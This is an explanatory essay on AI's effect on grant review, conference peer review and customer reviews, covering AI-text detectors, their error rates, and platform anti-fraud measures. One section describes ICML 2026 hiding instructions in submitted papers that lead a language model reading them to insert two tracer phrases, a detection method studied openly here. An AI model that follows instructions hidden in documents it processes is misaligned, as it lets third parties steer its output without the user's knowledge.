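Distributed peer review addresses the shortage of reviewers most directly. If every applicant reviews five proposals, each proposal gets five reviews, however many people apply. Applicants could mark down their rivals, but a funder can reduce this risk by splitting applicants into groups that compete separately and having each group review another group's proposals. Applicants may also know less about a topic than chosen experts do, and they can misuse chatbots as easily as any other reviewer.

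Like the "la Caixa" screener, desk rejection by staff can turn away good proposals without anyone finding out, because the experts never see them. UKRI is testing desk rejection with its Metascience Unit, which studies how research funding works, and could check for such mistakes from the start by sending some rejected proposals to full review.

The AI trial can't harm anyone, since UKRI has already decided on the applications. But it will measure how often the model agrees with past panels, which is not the same as good judgement. An 80% agreement rate, for example, would mean little without knowing how often two human panels agree. A recent model may also have been trained on papers from the funded projects, so it could identify the winners without being able to judge a new proposal. UKRI could reduce that problem by using applications submitted after the model's training data ends.

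### Track record, interviews or a lottery

These measures mostly help funders deal with large numbers of written proposals. Rees and his colleague James Wilsdon want funders to rely less on the proposal and more on what AI agents can't simulate, above all whether a researcher has delivered good ideas before.

This favours people who have already won grants. Suppose two equally able researchers each have a 20% chance of a grant, and only one wins. If a past grant doubles the chance of the next, the winner now has a 40% chance and the other still has 20%, although they differ only in luck. *Breaking the gatekeepers* (2025), an opinion article, argues that funding already favours senior investigators over early-career scientists and new ideas. At the NIH, the average age at which researchers first lead a major grant rose from 38 in 1995 to 42 in 2025. Publication counts also become a worse measure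 of researchers' work if AI helps them write more papers about the same amount of research.

Rees proposes judging track record "as appropriate to a researcher's career stage", which would stop a 30-year-old from competing with a 60-year-old's list of publications. But newcomers would still compete with each other on very little evidence, and the funder might fall back on the reputation of their supervisor or university. Reserving money for newcomers helps more directly. The NIH made 1,648 major grants to early-career researchers in the 2026 financial year, 25% more than its ten-year average, according to *NIH Awards Record 1,648 Early-Career Investigator Grants, Launches Generation Discovery* (2026). The NIH's *What We Heard From You Regarding the Proposed Cap* (2026) addresses comments on a plan to limit how many research project grants one person can hold at once.

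Interviews let newcomers show that they understand their own project, just as they let employers check the claims in a résumé. Funders interview only a shortlist because interviews take so much time. If three experts spent half an hour with each of the 16,836 applicants in the 2025 round of Marie Skłodowska-Curie fellowships, they would need more than 25,000 hours in total. "la Caixa" interviewed 90 of its 800 applicants in 2026 and rejected the rest, almost nine out of ten, on their written proposals. Its interviews are in person and in English, which favours confident speakers and people who can travel.

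Interviews change the result. In the 2020 round, candidates on a list of 12 moved an average of 3.79 places between the reviewers' ranking and the committee's. A random order would have given an average of 3.97. Among shortlisted candidates, the reviewers' scores therefore barely predicted who would do well at the interview.

The foundation takes the changes as evidence that interviews are essential. That is right if the committees learn something important from them, but the figures would look the same if the committees' own rankings were largely a matter of chance. In that case, drawing lots among the shortlisted candidates would work about as well and cost much less. Having two committees separately interview the same candidates would show which is true.

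Some of the foundation's checkers suggested holding a lottery much earlier, among all the proposals that pass the first screening, arguing that it would be cheap and fair. The foundation objected that about 30% of the proposals that reach reviewers are still immature. With 34 grants to award, a lottery at that point would give about ten to projects that weren't ready. This is a good argument against an early lottery, but it doesn't apply to one among proposals that reviewers have already judged good. When the top scores are close together, a draw among those proposals may lose little, because the ranking it replaces was already partly arbitrary.

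A late lottery is also better for newcomers than selection by reputation, because everyone in the draw has the same chance. But newcomers first have to get into the draw, and reviewers may consider their record at that stage. At "la Caixa", the leader and team count for 25% of the score, and project leaders need at least seven years of research experience after a PhD. Losing the draw may also hurt newcomers more, since an established researcher can usually rely on other grants until the next round.

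AI also creates a problem for lotteries by making proposals easier to write, because each acceptable proposal is another chance to win. If each has a 10% chance, submitting six instead of one raises an applicant's chance of winning at least one grant from 10% to 47%. A funder that draws lots therefore also has to limit how many proposals each applicant can submit. The NIH's limit of six would be too high for a lottery, but "la Caixa" already allows each project leader only one proposal per round.

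## Peer reviews written by models and the attempts to catch them

Some academic peer reviewers now use AI to write their reviews, as job and grant applicants use it to make their applications more persuasive. The best evidence comes from machine learning, the branch of computer science that produced language models. Its researchers publish mainly at large annual conferences, where several reviewers assess each paper and a more senior researcher, the area chair, weighs their reports.

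### Why reviewers are short of time

The 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) had 19,525 valid submissions. ICLR (2026) reports that 18,054 reviewers wrote 76,139 reviews, or about 4.2 each. Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review*, which summarises a Nature news report, describes the task as reviewing five papers in two weeks.

Reviewers work unpaid, and Verma (2026) points out in *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* that many of them are graduate students or recently finished their training. Submissions to the 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) roughly doubled to nearly 29,000. Its programme committee tripled to 28,000 people, so at least two-thirds of them can't have served on it the year before.

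The reviewing load is still growing. According to a social media post by Hiemstra (2026), ICLR 2027 received 60,000 submissions, more than all earlier years combined. If each paper received as many reviews as in 2026 and the number of reviewers stayed the same, each reviewer would have to write about 13 reviews. The organisers may remove some submissions before review, but they are unlikely to remove enough to bring the load back to its previous level.

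Reviewers also gain very little from writing a careful review. The blog post *ICLR, LLM-Generated Reviews, and What the Data Shows* lists limited accountability among the long-standing causes of poor reviews. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) requires that one author per submitted paper be nominated as a reviewer, so some people review only because they want to submit. They have much the same reason to skim as a recruiter with hundreds of cover letters.

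### Pangram's count at ICLR 2026

ICLR publishes its reviews. Graham Neubig, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, suspected that a chatbot had written some of the reviews he received and offered a reward for an analysis of all the conference's reviews. Pangram, a company that sells an AI-text detector, checked about 75,800 of them. *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated* (Emi, 2025) reports that the detector labelled 15,899 reviews, or 21%, as fully AI-written and found signs of AI in more than half.

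Pangram benefits commercially from a high figure, but others have found similar levels. Liang, Izzo and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale*, had already estimated that models wrote or substantially modified between 6.5% and 16.9% of the review text at four conferences in 2023 and 2024. They based the estimate on word frequencies, a method researchers later applied to NIH and NSF abstracts. *Are we still able to recognize pearls?* (2026) cites another study, which estimated that AI generated about 20% of 2025 reviews at ICLR and 12% at Nature Communications, a general science journal, so the practice extends beyond machine learning.

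Pangram found that the fully AI-written reviews were longer than the others and gave slightly higher scores, averaging 4.4 compared with 4.1 for fully human ones. Emi argues that reviewers must therefore be delegating their judgement, because scores would be the same if people used AI only to word their own opinions. But the higher scores could also arise if reviewers with little time or expertise are both more lenient and more likely to use a chatbot. Comparing AI-written and human-written reviews of the same paper would remove differences between papers, but not between reviewers. Earlier analyses differ on whether AI-written reviews are kinder or harsher.

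Papers with more AI text received lower scores. Emi contrasts this with research on models' preference for their own writing, but the averages combine reviews by people and by models, so they can't show how a model scores AI text. The scores may be lower because people who leave the writing to a chatbot also take less care over the research.

Few papers were fully AI-written, and 61% were mostly human-written. Plagiarism Today gives a plausible reason why reviewers used AI more than authors did: people choose to write papers and can do it in their own time, while reviews are compulsory and have tight deadlines.

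### How detectors work

One family of detectors measures how predictable a text is. A language model reads the text and calculates, for each word, how probable that word was given the words before it. The usual summary is called perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−average of log p)

where p is the probability of each word. If every word had a probability of 1/5, the perplexity is 5. If every word had a probability of 1/20, it is 20. Chatbots mostly choose likely words, so low perplexity suggests AI. But a person who writes in stock phrases also produces predictable text, and peer reviews are full of stock phrases.

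Newer detectors in this family try to correct for that. Fast-DetectGPT checks whether the words in a text are more probable than the alternatives a model might have produced in their place. Binoculars compares the text's perplexity with a measure of how well one model predicts another's output, so a topic that makes any text hard to predict counts for less.

The other family of detectors, which includes Pangram and GPTZero, learns from examples. The developers collect many human texts, have models write counterparts, and train a neural network to tell the two apart. These detectors work well on texts that resemble the training examples, but a new chatbot may write differently.

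*Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (Saha, Juneja and colleagues, 2026) tested five detectors on about 50,000 reviews. The human-written reviews date from 2017 or earlier, so no chatbot can have contributed to them. The researchers had models write new reviews of the same papers, expand the main points of human reviews into full reviews, or polish human reviews without changing their content. Many conferences allow only polishing. The table shows how often four of the detectors labelled each kind of review as AI-written in the harder part of the test, which used newer models and more varied instructions.

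| Detector | Written entirely by AI | Expanded by AI from a person's main points | Human, polished by AI | Human only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 98% | 93% | 3.1% | 0% |
| GPTZero | 96% | 89% | 3.4% | 1.0% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 70% | 63% | 4.6% | 0.2% |
| Binoculars | 22% | 14% | 0.1% | 0% |

The commercial detectors are now very good at separating fully AI-written reviews from fully human ones. Pangram's 0% false positive rate may be slightly too low, because the old reviews are public and may have been in its training data. But Pangram's own check gave a similar result, with no review from 2022 labelled as fully AI-written.

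Tests in 2025 gave more mixed results. Saha and colleagues cite one in which detectors mistook up to 40% of fully AI-written reviews for human work, and *Are we still able to recognize pearls?* lists a biomedical study in which the figure was 82.8%. But a 2025 benchmark by Jabarian and Imas found that commercial detectors had become accurate. The results probably differ mostly because the studies tested different detectors, so a claim that "AI detectors" do or don't work means little without the detector's name and version.

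Detectors are much worse at showing how a person and a model divided the work. A reviewer who reads the paper, lists its problems and has a chatbot write them up will usually get the same label as one who has the chatbot write the whole review without reading the paper. Detectors also wrongly flag some reviews that a chatbot only polished, as the rules permit, and the error rate depends on the chatbot. Pangram wrongly flagged 0.5% of the reviews polished by GPT-5 and 5.5% of those polished by Qwen-3-30B.

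Loosely worded instructions make this worse. When Saha and colleagues didn't tell the model to preserve the content, it sometimes added new points, and Pangram labelled about 20% of such reviews as AI-written. If 40% of ICLR's reviewers had polished their reviews this way, Pangram would have labelled 8% of all reviews as fully AI-written even though people had made the judgements. The 21% is therefore a reasonable estimate of how many reviews were largely worded by a model, but it probably overstates how many took their judgements from one.

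### How often an accusation is right

An editor with a flagged review needs to know how likely it is that a model wrote it. This depends on the detector's error rates and also on how common AI-written reviews are to begin with, which statisticians call the base rate. If p is the share of AI-written texts, c the share of those that the detector catches, and w the share of human texts that it wrongly flags, then

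share of accusations that are right = (p × c) / (p × c + (1 − p) × w)

Suppose a detector flags 90% of AI-written texts and 1% of human-written ones. If 50 of every 1,000 texts (5%) are AI-written, the detector correctly flags 45 of them and wrongly flags an average of 9.5 of the 950 human-written texts. About 83% of the texts it flags are therefore AI-written.

| Share of texts that are AI-written | Correct accusations per 1,000 texts | Wrong accusations per 1,000 texts | Accusations that are right |
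|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 | 9.9 | 48% |
| 5% | 45 | 9.5 | 83% |
| 20% | 180 | 8 | 96% |

Every row uses the same detector, but about half of its flags are wrong at a venue where hardly anyone uses AI, while only a small share are wrong at a conference like ICLR. Even a small share can harm many people. Among 76,000 reviews, 20% of them AI-written, the detector would lead to false accusations against the writers of about 600.

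Pangram wrongly flags far fewer than 1% of purely human texts, but many reviews mix human and AI writing. Suppose that out of 1,000 reviews, 200 are fully AI-written, 400 are written by humans and polished by AI, and 400 are purely human. At the rates in Saha and colleagues' test, Pangram would correctly flag about 197 of the AI-written reviews and wrongly flag about 12, all of them polished, so about 94% of its flags would be right. That is accurate enough to choose which reviews to reread, but not to punish someone without further evidence.

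### What ICLR did

ICLR's rules let reviewers use AI if they disclosed it and took responsibility for the result. In its first response to the complaints, in November 2025, ICLR announced that it would use detectors only to help find suspicious papers and reviews. Reviewers whose reports contained false claims or invented references could lose their own submissions.

The organisers then ran two detectors on every review and told area chairs which reviews both had labelled fully AI-written. The area chairs treated this label as one sign of low quality, much like a review being only a few lines long. Reviewers who repeatedly submit low-quality reviews will be dropped from future ICLR meetings.

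Requiring two detectors to agree reduces false positives. In Saha and colleagues' test, Pangram flagged 3.1% of polished reviews and GPTZero 3.4%. If their errors were independent, both would flag the same review only about 0.1% of the time. The real figure is probably higher, because similar wording is likely to cause errors in both.

This approach protects careful reviewers who used a chatbot for the wording, since the area chair can see that the criticisms make sense. But it adds work for area chairs, and a fluent AI-written review may look adequate to someone who hasn't studied the paper. ICLR's retrospective doesn't give the number of flagged reviews or excluded reviewers, so it's hard to judge how much the policy achieved.

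### Hidden phrases at ICML 2026

ICML took a different approach that didn't involve judging anyone's style. *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for LLMs in reviews* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2025) reports that, in surveys of past ICML reviewers, about 40% strongly preferred a ban on AI and about 30% strongly preferred to use it. Only 74 people answered the survey behind those figures, but the organisers reasonably concluded that any single rule would alienate many reviewers.

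The organisers offered two policies. Policy A banned all use of language models. Policy B let reviewers use them to understand a paper and its background and to polish a review, but not to find strengths and weaknesses or to write the review. Reviewers stated which policy they would accept, and authors could insist on Policy A. The organisers assigned Policy A only to reviewers who had chosen it or had said that either policy was fine.

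Each paper sent to reviewers contained an instruction that a language model could read but a person would not normally see. The instruction was to include two particular phrases in the review. The organisers drew the phrases at random for each paper from a list of 170,000. If both appeared in a review by someone under the ban, a model had almost certainly helped to produce it. Unlike the watermarks that some model providers build into their output, this signal comes from the paper rather than the model.

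Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, report that the test identified 795 reviews, about 1% of the total, by 506 reviewers. The organisers deleted these reviews and removed 51 reviewers from the pool because more than half of each person's reviews had failed the test. Of the 506 reviewers, 398 were reviewing as nominees for submitted papers, and ICML rejected the 497 papers that depended on those nominations. An early version of the post linked the rejections to all 506 reviewers, and some readers may still have that figure.

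The test's main advantage is that false matches happen only by chance. A list of 170,000 phrases contains about 14 billion possible pairs. If a human review happens to include five phrases from the list, they form ten pairs, and the chance that one of these is the pair chosen for that paper is about one in 1.4 billion. Across 80,000 such reviews, the chance of any false match would be less than one in 10,000.

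The organisers calculated that the probability of wrongly flagging even one review under the ban was 0.0001. This is a much stronger guarantee than a low error rate per review, which can still add up to many mistakes. It also doesn't depend on how people write, so a reviewer whose English resembles a chatbot's runs no extra risk. Rao, Kumar and colleagues, who developed the method, found no false positives when they applied their tests to more than 10,000 reviews (*Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews*, 2025).

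A person also checked every match, mainly to make sure the reviewer wasn't just pointing out the hidden instruction. But a match doesn't show how much the model contributed or whether the review was any good. The organisers acknowledged this and said they were judging only whether people had followed a rule they had accepted.

The 1% figure is a minimum because the test mainly catches people who paste in a model's output with little change. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Dudík, 2026) reports an anonymous post-conference survey in which 22.5% of respondents under the ban admitted using a language model. If half of ICML's roughly 17,000 reviewers worked under the ban, the test caught about 6% of that half. Some of those it missed may only have asked a chatbot to explain a concept, which would leave no trace in the review. Under the permissive policy, 36.5% of respondents admitted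 at least one forbidden use.

ICML also assigned some papers and reviewers to the two policies at random. The policy had almost no effect on scores, decisions or reviewers' confidence, though reviews under the permissive policy were 5.5 to 7% longer. This is useful evidence that allowing limited help did not distort the outcome, but weaker evidence about the effect of AI itself, because many people broke the rules under both policies.

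### Objections to the hidden instructions

The main track of the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS) later also adopted hidden instructions, and some reviewers objected publicly. In The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews*, the computer scientist Sören Auer argues that a trap which "presumes bad faith" damages the trust that reviewing depends on. Another researcher, Sara Atito, objects that reviewers are blamed too much for problems elsewhere in the system.

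Nihar Shah, ICML's scientific integrity chair, replies that the method works and that researchers overwhelmingly supported it because they were tired of colleagues pasting in AI-generated reviews without making any effort. Shah helped invent the method, so his assessment is not independent. The ICML organisers argue that acting against people who break an agreed rule protects trust rather than eroding it.

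ICML seems to have the stronger case on trust. Its reviewers could have asked for the permissive policy, and authors who insisted on the ban had a right to expect reviewers to follow it. Atito's objection is harder to answer, because catching 506 people did not reduce the workload, and deleting their reviews meant that area chairs had to find replacements.

The penalty also falls on people who did nothing wrong. ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* warns that a reviewer who breaks the AI policy may lose every submission they authored, regardless of merit. A doctoral student could have a year's work rejected because a co-author pasted in an AI-written review. The threat probably deters misuse better than any penalty for the reviewer alone, but it makes the low error rate essential.

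Hidden instructions can mislead honest reviewers too. Auer noticed one in a NeurIPS paper, assumed that its authors had planted it to manipulate AI reviewers, and at first rejected the paper. The NeurIPS committee told reviewers who asked about the instructions not to penalise authors, but other reviewers may have made the same assumption as Auer and not asked.

### Papers rejected by a text detector at NeurIPS 2026

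NeurIPS also has a track for position papers, which argue for a point of view instead of reporting new results. For 2026, its organisers required authors to write the papers substantially themselves and to use AI only for copy-editing or similar changes, and they enforced this rule with Pangram. NeurIPS rejected 178 of the 969 submissions (18.4%) without review or a normal right of appeal, and asked for proof of compliance for another 123.

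Pangram divides a paper into passages and flags those with an estimated probability of AI text above 0.75. The paper's score is the share of passages flagged. With the usual passages of 250 to 350 words, 28.2% of the submissions scored 100%. The organisers worried that a few AI-written sentences could get a long passage flagged, so they based their decisions on passages of about 100 words.

| Share of passages flagged | Other evidence | Result | Papers |
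|---|---|---|---|
| At least 90% | None needed | Rejected | 77 |
| At least 80% | Several suspicious papers by a sole author, or a co-author with another rejected paper | Rejected | 79 |
| At least 50% | Authors denied using AI or didn't declare it | Rejected | 22 |
| 80 to 90% | None | Asked for proof | 123 |

To check Pangram, the organisers ran it on 159 papers from a 2022 conference with a similar style, and it flagged fewer than half of the passages in each. They also tried 12 ways of using AI on ten short passages, and Pangram flagged none of the permitted uses. The first result is reassuring for people who write without AI, but ten passages are too few to show much about people who use it for editing. If Pangram wrongly flagged a fifth of edited passages, it would still flag none of ten about 11% of the time.

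Saha and colleagues' test suggests a false positive rate of about 3% for a single polished passage. If errors in different passages were unrelated, a polished paper would almost never have half of its passages flagged. But if the errors come from an author's style, they could recur throughout a paper, and up to about 3% of polished papers might fail. The true rate lies in that range, but nobody has measured it. ICML didn't face this problem because its phrases had nothing to do with anyone's style.

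Even a perfect detector would show only whether AI wrote the text, not who came up with the ideas. In *When is detecting AI-generated text worthwhile?*, Jessica Hullman (2026) illustrates this with a simple model in which 40% of authors write their own papers, 40% let AI do most of the thinking and writing, and 20% have their own ideas but let AI write them up. Almost every flagged paper comes from the last two groups, so about a third of flagged papers contain original thought.

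Whether to reject them all then depends on how bad each mistake is. If rejecting an acceptable paper is twice as bad as letting an unacceptable one through, rejection makes sense only when more than two-thirds of flagged papers are unacceptable. Here the share is exactly two-thirds. If a few more authors used AI just for the writing, the organisers would do better to read the papers than reject them all.

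The NeurIPS organisers would reply that authors knew the rule and that it covered the writing itself. They also argue that reviewers can't tell whether an author has checked an AI-written argument, so authors should have to prove it. Those asked for proof had to supply earlier versions of the paper showing that they had developed its content before the AI edits and checked the text afterwards. That is fair to ask of authors who were told in advance to keep such records, but the published rule required only a statement about AI use, so some honest authors may have had no drafts to show.

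### What authors and editors lose

A generated review can be plainly wrong. *ICLR, LLM-Generated Reviews, and What the Data Shows* describes one that criticized a paper for empty space, probably because the model couldn't read the figures. In another case, the authors withdrew a promising paper after two very negative reviews that Pangram labelled fully AI-written. The Decoder's *frustrated authors withdraw papers* reports that other authors also withdrew in protest.

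But bad reviews are common without AI, and a well-designed system can now review papers better than most people. *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) compared reviews of 124 academic papers by Claude Opus 4.8 and by well-paid experts. The AI reviews were better on every measure and made incorrect claims about a third as often. A different model did most of the judging and might have favoured AI text, but former journal editors who didn't know who had written the reviews also preferred the AI ones.

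The main loss is therefore often the reviewer's own judgment of the paper, rather than the quality of the comments. Authors can get good AI comments for themselves before they submit. Andreas, Van den Broeck and colleagues (2026), in *Making Google’s Paper Assistant Tool (PAT) available to ICLR submitters*, offered everyone submitting to ICLR 2027 free feedback from a Google tool. When ICML ran a similar programme, 35.4% of responding authors with theoretical results said the tool had found significant gaps that took more than an hour to fix. An author who has already dealt with such comments learns little from a reviewer who pastes in more of them, and still needs to know how someone in their field understands the paper and whether that person finds it convincing.

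An editor or area chair loses independent opinions. If three reviewers each make their own mistakes, averaging their scores cancels out part of the error. If all three used similar chatbots, they will tend to make the same mistakes. With a correlation of r between the errors of any two reviews, n reviews are worth only

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent ones. For three reviews and a correlation of 0.8, that is 3/2.6, or about 1.15. The editor sees three reports that agree and may feel confident, but has learned hardly more than from one.

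Emi notes that a long review used to suggest to editors that the reviewer had thought hard about the paper, but AI-written reviews are long regardless of effort. Cover letters lost their value in the same way. Emi also cites the economist Alex Imas, who says that checking whether an AI-written review is sound takes as much work as reviewing the paper. Generated reviews could crowd out careful ones because they are quicker to write and editors can't easily tell the two apart.

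An openly labelled AI review avoids much of this. For its 2026 conference, AAAI added one to the human reviews of each of 22,977 papers, for less than a dollar per paper. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports that survey respondents preferred the AI reviews to the human ones on several criteria, including technical accuracy. Area chairs knew which review came from a model and could weigh it accordingly. When a reviewer secretly submits a generated review, the area chair gets much the same comments but treats them as the opinion of an expert who has read the paper.

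## Customer reviews filtered and summarised by platforms

Shoppers, like journal editors, rely on reviewers having examined what they judge. A customer review suggests that the writer bought the product, used it and cared enough to write about it. Even a badly written review can suggest this, so help with the wording does less damage here than in a cover letter.

A review can be AI-written and still honest, as when a buyer gives a chatbot three complaints about a kettle they have bought and used, then posts the tidied version. People can also write fake reviews without any software. Polishing an honest review may still remove some information. *The Impact of LLM-Generated Reviews on Recommender Systems* (2026) found that AI reviews were more alike than human ones and slightly more positive. As in peer review, length is also a weaker sign of how much the writer cared.

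Readers seem to mind AI inventing a review more than AI editing one. Knight, Bart and Yang (2025), in *Generative AI and the Perceived Quality of User-Generated Content*, showed people reviews by humans and by ChatGPT, sometimes with the wrong label. Reviews labelled as AI-written got lower ratings for usefulness and persuasiveness, whoever had written them. In a second experiment, this penalty was smaller when people were told that AI had only edited the review. It largely disappeared when the researchers described the review as the result of a verified experience.

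Platforms disagree about whether customers may use AI to help write reviews. Amazon and Trustpilot told the Associated Press that customers could post AI-assisted reviews of genuine experiences, while Yelp requires people to write their own, according to The Star's *The Internet is rife with fake reviews. Will AI make it worse?* (2024). One reason for Yelp's stricter rule may be that it mostly covers local businesses and usually doesn't handle the sale, so it can't check purchases as easily as Amazon can.

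### How many reviews are AI-written

The best recent estimates of the share of customer reviews written by AI are around 2 or 3%. In *Three percent of front-page Amazon reviews are now AI-generated*, Spero (2025) reports that the detection company Pangram checked 30,000 reviews of 500 bestselling products and its detector labelled 909 as AI-written. Yelp says its software filtered out nearly 500,000 suspected AI reviews in 2025, about 2.3% of the 22 million it received. Both companies may have reason to report high figures, since Pangram sells detection and Yelp advertises its strictness, but both figures are modest. By comparison, Pew Research Center (2026) found signs of AI authorship in over a third of web pages published since ChatGPT's release.

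Older data fit this range. Knight and colleagues ran a different detector on Amazon reviews of camera equipment, and the share it flagged as AI-written rose from about 3% before ChatGPT to about 6% in 2023. Nearly all of the reviews flagged before ChatGPT must have been false positives, so the real increase was about three percentage points.

The true share could be higher, because many reviews are too short to classify. The detector Knight and colleagues used couldn't score 23% of their Yelp reviews for this reason. But people also have less reason to use a chatbot for a short review, since they can type 30 words in a minute.

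Pangram found that 93% of the AI-written reviews on Amazon had a "Verified Purchase" badge. Spero concludes that the badge is no longer a reliable sign of trust, but the figure doesn't show that. Some of these reviewers were probably ordinary customers who used a chatbot to describe the product, while sellers may have reimbursed others for the purchase. Spero also doesn't say what share of the human-written reviews had the badge. If it was also about 93%, AI-written reviews were about as likely as human-written ones to come from verified buyers.

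### Whether people or chatbots can spot a fake

Meng, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'*, tested whether people can recognise AI-written reviews of home and kitchen products. They took 25 real reviews from Amazon and had OpenAI's o1 model write 25 fake ones. They told the model to vary the length, use a casual tone and make about five mistakes in every ten reviews. Then 288 adults in the United Kingdom judged all 50 reviews, one at a time.

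Participants were right 50.8% of the time, about as often as if they had guessed. They judged 66% of the real reviews and 64% of the fake ones to be real. They more often called a review fake if it gave a high rating, whether or not it was real, so fake complaints were more likely to fool them than fake praise.

Seven leading language models from early 2025 did no better, scoring between about 35% and 50%. Most labelled nearly every review real, and on average they caught only 9% of the fakes.

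The experiment shows that a careful faker can fool people, but it used only 25 fake texts from one model. Careless fakes may be easier to spot. Asking a general chatbot for its opinion is also a poor way to detect fakes. In *Ghostwriters of the Marketplace*, Schäfer, Mofreh and Steinebach (2026) trained a detector on AI-written reviews of businesses. It was almost perfect on similar reviews but weaker on other kinds of text.

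Even a perfect detector of AI writing would flag an honest buyer who used AI and miss a paid reviewer who typed every word. Shoppers can also distrust the wrong products. *Misinformation and Mistrust* (Gandhi, Hollenbeck and Li, 2025) distinguishes two harms of fake reviews, misleading people about the product and reducing their trust in ratings generally. According to UCLA Anderson Review's *How Fake Customer Reviews on Amazon Distort Markets*, participants in this research repeatedly fell for products with fake reviews or suspected honest ones. Honest sellers then lose sales because others cheat.

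### Checking purchases and accounts

Platforms have much more information than the text of a review. When Amazon introduced its review summaries, it said that its models use an account's links to other accounts, sign-in activity and review history (quoted in Fortune, 2023). Yelp looks for many suspicious positive reviews from one internet address and for groups that trade reviews. Its staff also infiltrate online groups where people offer to buy reviews.

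These signs remain useful because a language model lowers only the cost of the text. *Five Stars Only* (Osborne, 2026) describes a market in which sellers offer free products or commissions for five-star reviews, often through Facebook. Suppose a seller loses $12 on each product it gives away, pays the reviewer $5 and spends $3 on a good text. AI would cut the cost of a fake review from $20 to $17. On a site that doesn't check purchases, the seller may not need to give away a product or pay a reviewer, so AI could remove most of the cost.

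A verified purchase is a costly signal in Spence's sense. An honest customer has already bought the product, so proving the purchase costs almost nothing extra, whereas a faker has to buy something they don't want or find someone to pay for it.

Patterns across accounts are also hard to disguise with better writing. Suppose a site has a million active reviewers, and two unrelated products have 1,000 reviewers each. By chance, about one person would review both (1,000 × 1,000 / 1,000,000). If 40 people have reviewed both, someone has probably organised them, however different and natural their reviews sound.

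An account's behaviour doesn't always reveal a fake review. A customer who accepts a refund for five stars has made a real purchase and may have years of normal activity. Osborne notes that the people who run these schemes have found sophisticated ways to avoid detection, and software agents could also make fake accounts look busy and ordinary. But each account still takes time to build, and each verified purchase requires money. Sherry He, a marketing researcher who has studied fake reviews, told the Associated Press that platforms should focus on account behaviour instead of discouraging honest customers from using AI.

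### What platforms say they remove

All the figures below come from the companies themselves. Digital Commerce 360 (2026) cites the first three from public data compiled by Capital One.

| Platform | Year | What the company reports |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 2024 | Blocked or removed more than 275 million fake reviews |
| Google | 2024 | Blocked or removed 240 million reviews that broke its rules, including fakes |
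| Trustpilot | 2024 | Removed about 4.5 million reviews, or 7% of the total |
| Yelp | 2025 | Removed 11% of about 22 million reviews and did not recommend another 17% |

These numbers don't show how common fake reviews are, because nobody outside the companies can check how many of the removed reviews were fake or how many fakes remain. More removals can mean more cheating or stricter policing. Yelp's moderators removed only 4% of reviews in 2023, according to its report for that year. AI is probably not the main reason for the increase since then. In 2025 Yelp also removed more than 889,800 accounts connected to fake airline phone lines. If each had posted one review, those reviews would account for over half of the increase.

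### Negative reviews on Trustpilot

In *The Role of AI in Online Reviews*, Lerman, Rigbi and Dover (2026) looked for signs of AI-written fake reviews on Trustpilot without trying to detect AI wording. Trustpilot hosts reviews of businesses and marks a review as verified if it can link the review to a confirmed transaction or experience. About 40% of the 13.8 million reviews from 2023 and 2024 were unverified. The researchers compared reviews from the week before and the week after ten dates on which OpenAI cut a price or released a cheaper or more efficient model. If cheaper or more efficient AI helps people fake reviews, unverified reviews should change more than verified ones.

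The share of one-star ratings among unverified reviews rose by 0.34 percentage points relative to verified reviews, and the share of five-star ratings fell by 0.46 points. The researchers suggest that some firms use AI to attack competitors. Trustpilot had already removed the reviews it judged fake, so the data would exclude any fake praise it had caught.

The effect came from new models, not from price cuts. Generating a typical 33-word review already cost well under a tenth of a cent in early 2023, so further price cuts would have given people little reason to start faking reviews.

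The link to AI is nevertheless uncertain. The statistical tests allow for similarities between reviews of the same company, but there were only ten dates, and other events in those weeks could have affected many companies at once. For example, the week after the December 2024 release includes Christmas, when late deliveries might lead angry customers to post unverified reviews. The researchers also found no significant change in the number, length or similarity of reviews over the full week, although they saw some signs of short bursts.

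Hiding unverified reviews would make it harder to post fakes, but it would also hide real complaints. Even before the new models came out, unverified reviews were about one star lower on average than verified reviews of the same companies. Lerman and colleagues point out that businesses may mostly encourage satisfied customers to leave verified reviews, and that unhappy customers may prefer to stay anonymous.

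### Amazon's AI summaries

Many shoppers no longer need to read individual reviews. In August 2023, Amazon began adding a short AI-written summary of customers' opinions to some product pages, based only on reviews from verified purchases.

*Less to Process, More to Express*, an October 2025 working paper by Yi Su and colleagues, used Amazon's introduction of review summaries as a natural experiment to study their effect on later reviews. According to the abstract, reprinted in Lewis's *Selling Advice* (2026), reviews became significantly more diverse after the summaries appeared, and the effect was stronger for products with widely varying ratings or short descriptions. The abstract does not give the size of the change.

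The researchers attribute this to summaries saving people the work of reading other reviews, which lets them concentrate on what was different about their own experience. Someone who sees that everyone praises a kettle's speed may write about its awkward lid instead. AI text tends to be uniform, but here a model wrote only the summary, and customers still wrote the reviews.

An unusual detail in a review is unlikely to appear in the platform's next summary. Zhai and Ching (2026) argue in *AI Summary Overrepresents Fake Reviews* that Amazon's summaries give too much weight to fake reviews, because the summaries concentrate on themes that many reviews share and fake reviews tend to resemble one another. Suppose a kettle has 80 real reviews that each mention one common theme and 20 fake ones that each mention three. The fake reviews make up a fifth of the total but supply 60 of the 140 mentions,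 or 43%.

If both findings are right, summaries could become less reliable over time, because honest customers would stop repeating the common themes while paid reviewers kept repeating them. Honest reviews polished by AI might also get too much weight if they sound alike. Amazon could reduce the problem by giving less weight to reviews from suspicious accounts. Limiting summaries to verified purchases helps less, because it still includes reviewers whom the seller has reimbursed.

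### The US rule on fake reviews and the Rytr case

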